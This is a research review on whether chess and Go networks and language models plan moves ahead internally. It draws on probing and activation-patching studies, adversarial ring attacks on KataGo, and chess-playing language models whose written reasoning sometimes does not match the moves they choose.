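In an appendix on limitations, Sandmann and colleagues present their findings as an existence proof that a network can override a solution it has computed. They say they can't tell whether the cause is chess, Leela's rescaling after each addition, or something common to neural networks. Comparing Leela with a version that rescales before each step would help, but the Leela developers have not made one.

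In the same appendix, the researchers argue that the conditions behind these overrides are general. Almost every network learns by reducing an average loss with parameters shared across all its inputs, so it acquires habits that are right on average but can conflict with a specific calculation. Without an outside search to correct it, an override would directly affect the network's behaviour. The researchers expect the problem to be harder to train away in language models that learn to reason by sampling chains of thought. Leela's search can overcome a move's low initial probability because it carries values back up its tree. Sampling has no such mechanism, so a model that rarely tries the right approach rarely receives the reward that would encourage it. The argument is reasonable, but none of the chess experiments tests it.

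### The algorithm and the output

In the toy networks, finding the algorithm nearly explained the output. The tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied did have a rule of thumb in its last layers that ignored the goal, but the rule rarely caused a wrong answer because the network solved only one kind of puzzle.

Leela learned to play whole games, and look-ahead supplies only part of a move's score. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, zeroing the single L12H12 weight lowers the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds drop of 1.79. That is a large effect by the test Jenner and colleagues used, but the network plays a losing retreat with or without the weight. A weight can therefore have a causal effect on a move's score without changing which move the network plays.

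A missed mate is also weaker evidence that the network couldn't find the solution. In some of the longer mates that networks miss, the right move may have ranked first at layer 12 or 13 and then lost to a quieter move. The falling success rate on longer mates had looked like a limit on how far a network can calculate or how many patterns it has stored. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to read the middle layers on the mates a network misses, and check by ablation that the right move ranked first because of the later moves and not just because it was a capture.

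## Do Go networks tell the same story?

The evidence that Leela looks ahead comes from lines of three to seven moves, which are short enough for a stored pattern to cover. In Go, a tactic called the ladder forces both sides' moves and can run for dozens of moves, so it is a harder test of both the lookahead and stored-pattern explanations.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

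In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender extends the group by one stone, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats, and the stones advance diagonally across the board like a staircase. At the edge the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path, the group reaches it and escapes. The attacker has to know whether there is a ladder breaker before starting. The amateur player xela writes in the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading a ladder can mean looking about 60 moves ahead.

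A ladder advances one point diagonally every four moves, so 60 moves cover about 15 points. A network that simulated one move per layer would need 60 layers for this, more than Go networks usually have. But the outcome of a simple ladder depends on whether a defending stone stands on the diagonal path, and a network can check the path without playing out the moves.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

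Many Go programs, from AlphaGo to KataGo, work out ladders with a separate routine and feed the result to the network, but Leela Zero's network receives only the stones from the last eight positions and the colour of the player to move. Haoxing Du (2023) chose Leela Zero for this reason in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, and studied its network without MCTS. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go from self-play alone. Its network is convolutional, with 40 layers of 256 channels and 47 million parameters.

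Du made 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder. The two boards in a pair differed only in that one had a breaker. The policy network gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it (both figures come from averaging log probabilities). Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured how much of the difference they explained:

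effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without).

An effect of 0 means that the copied activations changed nothing. At 100%, the network treats the board as though the breaker were there.

Most of the effect came from channel 118. Patching it in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Channel 118 holds one number per point on the board, so Du changed only 1,805 numbers (5 × 19 × 19).

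The judgement also forms very early, by layer 4, which is almost as soon as information about the breaker can arrive. Information can travel at most two points in any direction in each of Leela Zero's layers. In Du's example, the breaker can't influence the ladder move until at least four layers have passed, so it must be about seven or eight points away. A player reading the ladder move by move would need roughly 30 moves to reach it.

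Du wanted to find out whether the network searches internally. Plots of activations made some channels look as if they were playing out the ladder, but interventions showed that these channels had no causal role in the decision. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and doesn't search.

Channel 118 isn't specific to ladders. When Du moved a black stone so that no ladder remained, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel apparently tracks whether a defending stone stands in the way, and other parts of the network determine whether that affects the move.

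Du traced much less of how the channel gets its information. A set of 154 important layer-and-channel pairs accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. The detailed analysis covers just one of the four diagonal directions, which a convolutional network has to learn separately, although two collaborators found a similar early channel for each of the other three. All the breakers were single stones on artificial boards.

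The ladders in the dataset had only two starting lengths, because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Du suggests that the cause is training data, since good players see how a ladder will end and rarely play it out. The errors on longer ladders fit the shortcut explanation, because a network that followed the moves should also be able to judge a ladder that had already run for a while.

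The study is convincing about simple ladders, but it gives less evidence about look-ahead in Leela Zero generally. Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles in which rules of thumb were likely to fail. Du tested a tactic with a shortcut that nearly always works, and training would favour the shortcut because it takes so little computation. Real ladders can have breakers much more complicated than a single stone on the path, and those ladders would be a fairer test.

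### Rings that fool the strongest programs

Go programs also need to judge which groups will survive. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes. The opponent can play in an eye only if doing so captures the group, which is impossible while the other eye is open. Deciding whether a group has two eyes, or enough liberties to win a race against its attackers, may mean following a long chain of stones across the board.

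*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, whose network was convolutional at the time. The researchers trained an adversary that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary.

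The new adversary got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded and captured the group. Go players call this a cyclic attack. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture. The adversary isn't a strong player, and human amateurs beat it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The table combines results from both groups. A visit is one MCTS simulation, and the adversary used 600 per move.

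| Program under attack | Network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, passing trick blocked | Convolutional | No search | 100% |
| KataGo 2022, passing trick blocked | Convolutional | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo 2022, unmodified | Convolutional | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, unmodified | Convolutional | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo 2022, unmodified | Convolutional | 10 million | 72% |
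| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | Convolutional | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | Convolutional | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | Convolutional | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Convolutional | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program by Tseng and colleagues | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for one million and ten million visits come from 50 games each. From May 2023 onward, each row shows an adversary that had been trained further, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean KataGo got worse.

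KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. MCTS looks ahead, but if the value network rates the ring as safe on most of the boards the search reaches, the search is unlikely to examine the lines in which the ring dies. So these results mainly show a fault in evaluation, and a network that looked ahead internally would make the same mistake if it judged the final position this way. They don't show whether KataGo's network represents future moves.

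### Counting around a loop

A comment under Du's post suggests that the weakness may arise because the network counts eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone, and on a ring the same count can go around more than once.

Suppose the network counts eyes at each stone by adding the count passed along the chain from the left to the count passed from the right. In a long chain with one eye at the left end, a stone in the middle receives 1 from the left and 0 from the right, for a correct total of 1. If the ends of the chain join into a ring, the count from that one eye travels both ways round, so a stone opposite the eye receives 1 from each side, for a total of 2. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes almost never die, so the network predicts with near certainty that the ring is safe.

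A correct procedure would have to track which eyes it had already counted. The graph networks that Saparov and colleagues trained seem to avoid this problem because they merge sets of nodes, and merging a set with itself adds nothing.

Nobody has traced this mechanism in a Go network, but Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that were identical except for one stone, which closed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results suggest where the error arises but not which calculation causes it.

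The commenter thinks eyes are better to study than liberties. KataGo receives information about liberties as input, as Du notes, so a simple miscount is a less likely explanation for its mistakes. Leela Zero has to work out liberties itself, and the comment cites known positions in which it can't tell that a large group has only one left. Expert players also care less about the exact number of liberties than about how many moves a capture would really take, so an exact count is less useful to learn.

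Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong convolutional program. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win almost no games against either program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were running at 100,000 visits per move.

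Retraining gives the best evidence that KataGo has not learned a general procedure for judging rings. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. By the end of each round it beat that adversary over 95% of the time when it searched, but the next adversary usually found a new ring that worked. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to humans and make the attack no harder to defend against. A network that had learned to judge rings correctly would not need separate training for each variety.

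One attack that doesn't use rings involves look-ahead more directly. KataGo gives away two stones, the adversary captures them, and KataGo plays as if it could then capture a stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups has now come back to life. The sequence takes three moves. With 512 visits per move, the December 2023 version of KataGo lost 91% of its games against this attack, though extra search helps more here than against rings.

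KataGo's inputs mark moves that the repetition rule forbids on the current board. To detect the problem before giving the stones away, the network would have to compute which move the rule will forbid two moves later, and it evidently doesn't. Positions where the rule matters are rare, so the failure doesn't show that KataGo never looks three moves ahead. But a procedure that played moves forward and applied the full rules at each step would not make this mistake, however rare the position.

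All these positions came from a program looking for KataGo's weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how often its judgement fails in ordinary games. They show that a network can play at a superhuman level with search while relying on rules that nearly always work but fail in a way most beginners could learn to avoid.

### Transformers for Go

The ladder results and most of the ring results come from convolutional networks, while Leela is a transformer. KataGo's developer suggested that convolution might cause the trouble with rings, because convolutional networks would tend to learn a local rule for judging groups.

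Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a 16-layer vision transformer, which processes the board much like an image. The program learned from games against itself, using a method similar to KataGo's. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained further to attack it, even with twice as much search. The original adversary, trained only against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5%. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so distance across the board can't be the main problem. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. They think self-play training is a likely one, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its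 blind spots. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

The few other studies of transformers in Go mostly measure playing strength. *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) trained transformer-based networks on existing games instead of self-play, and found one design about as good as convolutional networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, partly to handle rings and ladders better. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet outplayed a convolutional network of similar size and made fewer mistakes on a set of ring positions, but was still vulnerable.

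KataGo switched to transformers only in 2026. The first official version to support them came out on 29 July, and the developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began switching to them in late August. In mid-September the developers suspected that training problems were still holding the transformers back. The strongest network on the project's site, kata1-tf3-b11c768, is presumably a transformer, given the "tf" in its name.

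None of these projects reports a test for look-ahead inside its transformer, and nobody else appears to have published one. The evidence on transformers in Go is therefore limited to one self-play network that fails on rings, a hybrid that fails less often, and new KataGo networks whose internals nobody seems to have examined. Du's results on Leela Zero don't contradict the chess results, because the architecture, the game and the way of choosing positions all differed.

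Du's experiment would need some changes to work on a Go transformer. Attention can connect a breaker to the ladder move in one layer, so an early answer would no longer rule out much. Researchers could instead patch the empty points along the ladder's path, as Jenner and colleagues patched the squares of future moves. If the network plays the ladder out, what it stores at those points should affect its answer even when the breaker is much further along. They would also need a network without KataGo's ladder inputs, which already contain the answer. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer is unsuitable because it receives those inputs too.

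## What changes when a language model learns the game from text?

Leela and the Go networks receive the board itself, with a fixed place in the input for every square or point. A language model that learns from written games receives only a list of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and has to work out where the pieces stand. Leela was trained to copy the choices of a strong search, while a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, even when that text records a blunder.

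### Chess one character at a time

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess to find out what a language model learns from the text of chess games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They read each game one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, and were trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules.

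Karvonen built on work with Othello. Li and colleagues had recovered the state of the board from the activations of a network trained on random legal games, and Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes could do this. The same techniques had worked poorly on a network trained on 132,921 Othello games between people, and Karvonen suspected that this dataset was too small.

The 16-layer chess network made a legal move 99.8% of the time, and the 8-layer network 99.6%. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo, they scored 64% and 46%. The larger network's score would put it at about 1400. Its input fits only about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped each game after 90 and used Stockfish's evaluation to award a win to any side more than a pawn ahead.

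The networks weren't reciting stored games. In a random sample of 100, every game had left the training data by the 10th turn.

### The board inside the network

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. Each probe took as input the network's 512 activations at a single character. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. Probes on networks with random parameters reached about 75%, probably because many squares are empty or seldom change.

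He then edited the board inside the network. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the game text unchanged. If the network relies on this internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer network's moves that were legal on that board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's record of other pieces, so some of the remaining errors may come from the method.

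This is better evidence than the AlphaZero probes gave, because it shows the network uses what the probe reads. But Karvonen checked only whether the moves were legal, not whether they were good moves on the edited board.

Finding that a network tracks the present board does not show that it looks ahead. The present board follows from the moves already played, and a network needs it to make legal moves. None of Karvonen's probes tested for future moves.

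Karvonen's networks have to reconstruct the board, whereas Leela receives it as input, and this may leave them fewer layers for look-ahead. The probes were most accurate after layer 6 in the 8-layer network and after layer 12 in the 16-layer one, so only two and four layers remain after that point. The networks may start evaluating moves earlier, though, in which case they would lose fewer layers to reconstruction.

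The 2021 paper *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* used prompting rather than probing to test whether a language model tracks the board. It found that giving a model the board during training helped when the dataset was small. Language models can evidently infer the board from moves alone, but they need many games to learn how.

### A network that imitates its players

A model can predict human moves better if it can estimate how strong the players are. Karvonen's probes distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% in a network with random weights.

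He also averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted their average over 2,000 games between weak players. Adding this difference to the activations should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish's weakest level over 5,000 games per setting.

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
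|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the skill vector helped little in normal games but multiplied the score by 2.6 in games that opened with random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the network predicts more bad moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

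Another of his models also imitates its training games, in which a strong engine always played White. When *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested it against Stockfish, its rating was 2000 as White but 1301 overall.

A text-trained network learns to predict players' moves, so it can play below its ability. A weak move may mean that the network can't find a better one, or that it predicts that the player whose moves it is predicting would miss the better one. Look-ahead would help it predict a strong player's moves but could make its predictions of a weak player's moves less accurate.

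### General language models at the board

Models trained on text of all kinds vary widely in how well they play chess. When *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* retested a version of GPT-2 that researchers had adapted to chess in 2020, the model lost every game to Stockfish's weakest level through repeated illegal moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, was far better, with a rating of 1755 against other programs in the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues. It named each move directly, without writing out any reasoning, as Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) note in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*.

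Later models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this did not make them strong players at first. The best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached about 758 Elo against a weakened engine. *Game Arena* (2026) rated models available in February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325, o3 at 1009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. The *Game Arena* ratings come from games among the models, so o3's higher rating there doesn't show that it improved. The weaker models' positions steadily worsened as their games went on.

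By October 2026, the best general models played chess at the level of strong club players. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 2071, on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. Each estimate is based on 32 games, so either could easily be off by 100 points, and it's uncertain which model is stronger. The median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2730. If the scales are comparable, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against such a player. Newer models may do better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, but on games such as Lines of Action, and those ratings can't be converted into chess ratings.

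Much of this strength seems to come from the written reasoning. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 96% of mate-in-one puzzles and 96% of mate-in-two puzzles, while GPT-5-chat, which answers without long reasoning, solved 44% and 64%. The samples are small, apparently 25 puzzles of each type, and the two versions may differ in other ways. A model that writes thousands of words before moving has run thousands of forward passes, so its rating is weak evidence of what one pass can do.

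Puzzle scores can also overstate how well a model plays full games. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* introduces C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model trained on chess puzzles, which finds the first move in 48.1% of puzzles. Bhaskar and colleagues had it play 32 full games, and it lost them all.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a character-level model with 25 million parameters, on positions paired with their best moves. It beat C1-4B on puzzles, and on 300 mates in one, two or three it found 84.6% of the moves. ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter language model trained on chess text from the web, found 27.9%. Tang concludes that such scores mostly reflect pattern matching. KinGPT learned from 13.3 million positions in the same database as the test puzzles, though not from the test positions themselves, so its scores do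 show how far training on puzzles goes. But Tang did not look inside the network, so how KinGPT chooses its moves is an open question.

### Does the written reasoning choose the move?

A model's explanation of a move may not describe how it chose the move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied this by training Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out reasoning, gave an answer and received a reward based on an engine's evaluation. The model was given each position as a grid of letters rather than a list of moves, so it didn't have to reconstruct the board.

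The researchers compared several kinds of example for the first stage, and two worked best. "Best Move" examples give a position and the engine's preferred move, with no reasoning. "Best Line" examples train the model to write out the principal variation, which is the next four to six moves of best play for both sides, and then the resulting change in the engine's score. The larger runs each used 60 million tokens of examples, followed by about 16,000 reinforcement-learning problems.

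The table gives results after both stages. Move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, and is calculated only from legal answers. Reasoning quality is a score out of 10 from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, for how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was, where faithful means that the final move agrees with the reasoning.

| Model | Legal moves | Move rank | Reasoning quality | Unusual mates solved |
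|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8% | 0.56 | 6.3 | 0% |
| Best Move | 98% | 0.82 | 2.2 | 5.3% |
| Best Line | 93% | 0.75 | 5.1 | 8.5% |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 98% | 0.83 | 4.8 | 14.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 0.66 | 7.0 | 78.3% |

The Best Move model chose good moves but wrote poor reasons for them. In one example, its text discusses moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, but the model then plays a pawn from b2 to b3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model has already selected a move and the text only rationalises it. If so, the calculation or pattern that produced the move is in the activations, and reading the explanation won't reveal it.

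The Best Line model's reasoning agreed with its moves much more often. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a model's plan, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the moves, because the researchers did not change the written line to see whether the move changed with it. The judge is also imperfect. Its faithfulness scores had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. Its scores also did not account for factual errors, so the untrained Qwen scored 6.3 although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

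The last column uses 600 positions from the out-of-distribution tests described earlier, including boards full of knights and rooks, where the task is to find an immediate checkmate. The trained models mostly failed, while gpt-oss-120b, a general model that chose worse moves in ordinary positions, solved more than three quarters. A model can find a checkmate by checking moves one at a time in writing, whereas having learned which moves tend to be good helps less when the board looks strange. But gpt-oss-120b also differs greatly from the trained models in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of written reasoning. The best trained model also did badly in full games against o3, which the researchers attribute partly to training that neglected openings.

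### Search written out as text

A language model can also learn to write out a search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV (multi-action-value), a DeepMind model that plays chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but it learned only from game data written as text and can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. It can also write the position that follows a given move, and did so correctly for 99.6% of randomly generated boards.

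With these skills, MAV can supply an MCTS program with the legal moves, the resulting positions and their values, so the program needs no separate chess rules or evaluation. The ratings below are not comparable with the Lichess figures above because they use a scale based on Stockfish's computer-chess ratings. On that scale, DeepMind's earlier searchless network scores 2926.

| Simulations per move | Rating |
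|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Schultz and colleagues call this external search. In their other method, internal search, the model writes the whole search in one answer, without an outside program to run the tree. To teach MAV to do this, they built search trees from positions that Stockfish had scored, converted the trees into text, and trained the model further on a mixture of 40% search text and 60% data of the original kind. The prompt sets how many moves to explore at each position and how many moves deep to go.

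Suppose MAV rates three moves for White at 60%, 55% and 50%. It then writes out the position after each move and rates the opponent's replies. If the best replies reduce White's chances to 20%, 52% and 45% respectively, the model replaces its original ratings with these values and plays the second move. In one of the paper's examples, MAV initially rates a queen move highest, but after the written search it chooses a capture on g6, the only winning move.

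MAV produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Its playing strength rose with search size, up to the largest search the researchers tested, which explored four moves at each position to a depth of two.

This satisfies the definition of learned search, since the model compares several lines before it chooses. But it spreads the comparison over many forward passes and stores the intermediate results in the text, so the search can go deeper than a single pass would allow, and a reader can follow each step. The model also searches because the researchers trained it on finished searches. The experiment shows that a transformer can carry out a search after training on such examples, but not whether training on good moves alone would produce one. It also doesn't show how MAV arrives at the value of each position, which could itself involve look-ahead.

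Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried written search, but it hurt their model's play. They described Stockfish's search trees in ordinary English, including rejected moves and the reasons for rejecting them. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on this text had an average move rank of 0.53, and 46% of its moves were pointless, such as shuffling a rook or pushing a pawn at the edge of the board. In a separate test, a small model trained on the same text came to predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty. Most of these were stock phrases, so the model was apparently learning how searches are worded. Schultz and colleagues used a compact format with few filler words and started from a model that already judged positions well. The starting model may matter more than the format, because a search is only as good as its evaluations of the positions where its lines end.

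Bhaskar and colleagues used search to improve a model's explanations. Their model, Queen, combines a language model with a Leela network and reads Leela's activations as it writes. In each round of training, Queen analyses the positions after its most promising moves and merges these analyses into one explanation of the original position, including why the alternatives are worse. Training on the merged explanations teaches it to write such explanations without the extra analysis. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

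The researchers say that this improves the model's "implicit search and look-ahead capabilities". They cite its rating, puzzle results and the quality of its explanations, but none of these shows what happens inside the model. Queen's chess knowledge comes largely from Leela, so the result is weak evidence about what a network can learn from text.

### The missing look-ahead test

Nobody appears to have tested a chess model trained on move text for look-ahead in the way researchers have tested Leela. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all worked on Leela.

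The experiments would need some redesign. Leela keeps a list of numbers for each square, so an experimenter can copy the activations at h4 alone. Karvonen's networks keep a list for each character of the game text, and a single list holds the whole board, so the experimenter would have to use a probe's direction to change only the part that represents h4. The network writes the knight sacrifice on g6 as "N", "g", "6", and writing the "N" largely limits it to a knight move, so any look-ahead that favours the sacrifice should be detectable before the "N".

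Altering the position is also harder, because the input contains no board to which an experimenter could add a pawn. Researchers could instead use Karvonen's method to edit the network's internal board. In a position where the sacrifice fails because a black bishop can drop back to h6, they could delete the bishop. If the network then favours the sacrifice, its choice depends on a piece that matters only on a later move. A network that had stored the pattern with an exception for the bishop would also pass this test, so researchers would still need probes for the third move and tactics kept out of the training data.

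The bigger obstacle is finding a suitable network. The tests need difficult puzzles that the network solves, and a model that plays at about 1400 and imitates human mistakes will solve few of them. Adding the skill direction might help. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is stronger, but OpenAI has not released its parameters, so outside researchers can't patch its activations. KinGPT may be the most practical choice for a first attempt. Tang has published the model, and its best version solves 74.5% of the mate puzzles from start to finish. It reads positions written as text instead of lists of moves, so researchers could use it to test look-ahead in a character-level language model that doesn't have to track the board.

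## How much can a chess result say about a pretrained language model?

KinGPT takes text as input but learned only chess, while the models behind chatbots learned from all kinds of text, very little of it about chess. Look-ahead in a chess network is evidence about these models only if the conditions that produced it also roughly hold for them.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests a tiny transformer and large language models on the same puzzle. A start node has several branches, each a chain of the same length, and the network must name the first node of the branch that ends at the target. If the branches are A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I and the target is F, the answer is D. The branches look alike from the start node, so the network has to trace the chain that contains the target, and it has to do this in a single forward pass because it outputs only the answer. The table compares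 the paper's tiny transformer with Leela and with Qwen3-32B, one of the open language models tested.

| | Toy network | Leela | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 million | 109 million | About 32 billion |
| Training signal | The right answer to a random puzzle | A search program's distribution over moves, and the result of the game | The next token of text, then further training on answers |
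| Input | A graph written as a list of tokens | A board, with one list of numbers per square | Any text |
| Attention | From earlier tokens only | Between all squares, in both directions | From earlier tokens only |
| Tasks | One puzzle | One game | Anything people write about |
| Several passes per answer | No | Only with a search program outside the network | Yes, by writing out its reasoning |

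Some of these differences weaken the inference from Leela to language models, because they gave Leela an incentive to look ahead that language models lack, while others favour look-ahead in language models and so strengthen the inference.

### Labels that come from a search

Leela's policy targets were a search program's visit counts, so they already contained the results of looking ahead. Leela could lower its loss by reproducing those results, and internal look-ahead is one way to do so. DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish's scores, which also come from a search. Pretrained language models instead learn to predict text, and this difference weakens the inference from chess networks to language models more than any other.

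Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong oracle, a program that already gives good answers, and that the network is unlikely to do much better than the oracle. For most text, such as a letter or a news report, no program can search the possible continuations and label the best one, so the training target is the next token that the writer produced.

Text preserves some of its writer's deliberation. A published proof usually gives only the steps that worked, but an annotated chess game may include a line that the player considered and rejected. Looking ahead sometimes helps a model predict such text, but the tokens where it helps are scattered among a great many where it isn't needed.

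Pretraining also hides the consequences of planning badly. Suppose the training text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant." A model that looks only one word ahead will tend to predict "a", the more common article. This increases its loss at that token, but the training procedure then supplies the real word, "an", so the mistake does not affect what follows. This is called teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, take up an earlier suggestion that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. They think models may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to lower their loss.

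Leela learned from an earlier network's games, so, like a pretrained language model, it was not trained on the results of its own choices. But its training targets came from a search that had already taken each move's consequences into account. A language model's target is the next word a writer chose, which is a less reliable guide to consequences.

A language model can also learn from problems whose text gives the answer without the steps, but experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that this signal is weak. Their tiny transformer learned to trace chains of three steps but not four. During training, it first learned to name any node next to the start, which is no better than guessing a branch. It then either learned the whole method or memorised the training graphs. A network that traced three steps of a four-step chain would still give the wrong answer, so training did not reward partial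 progress.

Each of these networks was trained on chains of a single length. In the graph experiments by Saparov and colleagues, small networks learned to look much further ahead when the training data mixed easy and hard problems. Leela's games contain both short and long tactics, and ordinary text has a similar mix, so the results of Xu and colleagues may understate what pretraining can teach.

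### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many language models continue training after pretraining, and some of this later training looks more like Leela's. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several chains of reasoning for the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely.

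Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a search over text. Each node in Leela's search tree is a chess position. In the text tree, each node is a token and a chain of reasoning is one path. In both cases the network guides the search and is trained to favour what the search finds. A language model trained in this way therefore does have training targets produced by search, at least in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Hanna and Ameisen add that when a model is trained on its own output, its poor planning affects that output, which may strengthen the incentive to plan.

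Unlike MCTS, sampling can't correct a low initial probability. If every sampled chain fails, they all receive the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that this is one reason reinforcement learning took so long to work on language models. Pretraining first had to produce models that sometimes succeeded.

Leela's network is also trained to match the result of a search in a single pass, whereas a reasoning model is rewarded after writing as much as it needs, so it can try an approach, find that it fails and start again. Training still favours some internal foresight, because the model chooses each token in a single pass and a chain of reasoning that begins with a promising step succeeds more often. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore probably makes the chess results more relevant to language models, though it requires less of a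 single pass than Leela's training did.

### Room to write

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the chain from the target back to the start. These models learned to solve 20-step problems, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates. Without writing, no model they trained learned chains of more than five steps. Because writing out the steps is so easy to learn, a language model has less need to learn internal search, which weakens the inference from Leela.

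The limits of a single forward pass don't apply to a language model that can write out intermediate steps. Even if Leela relied only on stored patterns, such a model might still plan well. MAV, for example, writes out a search tree before choosing its move.

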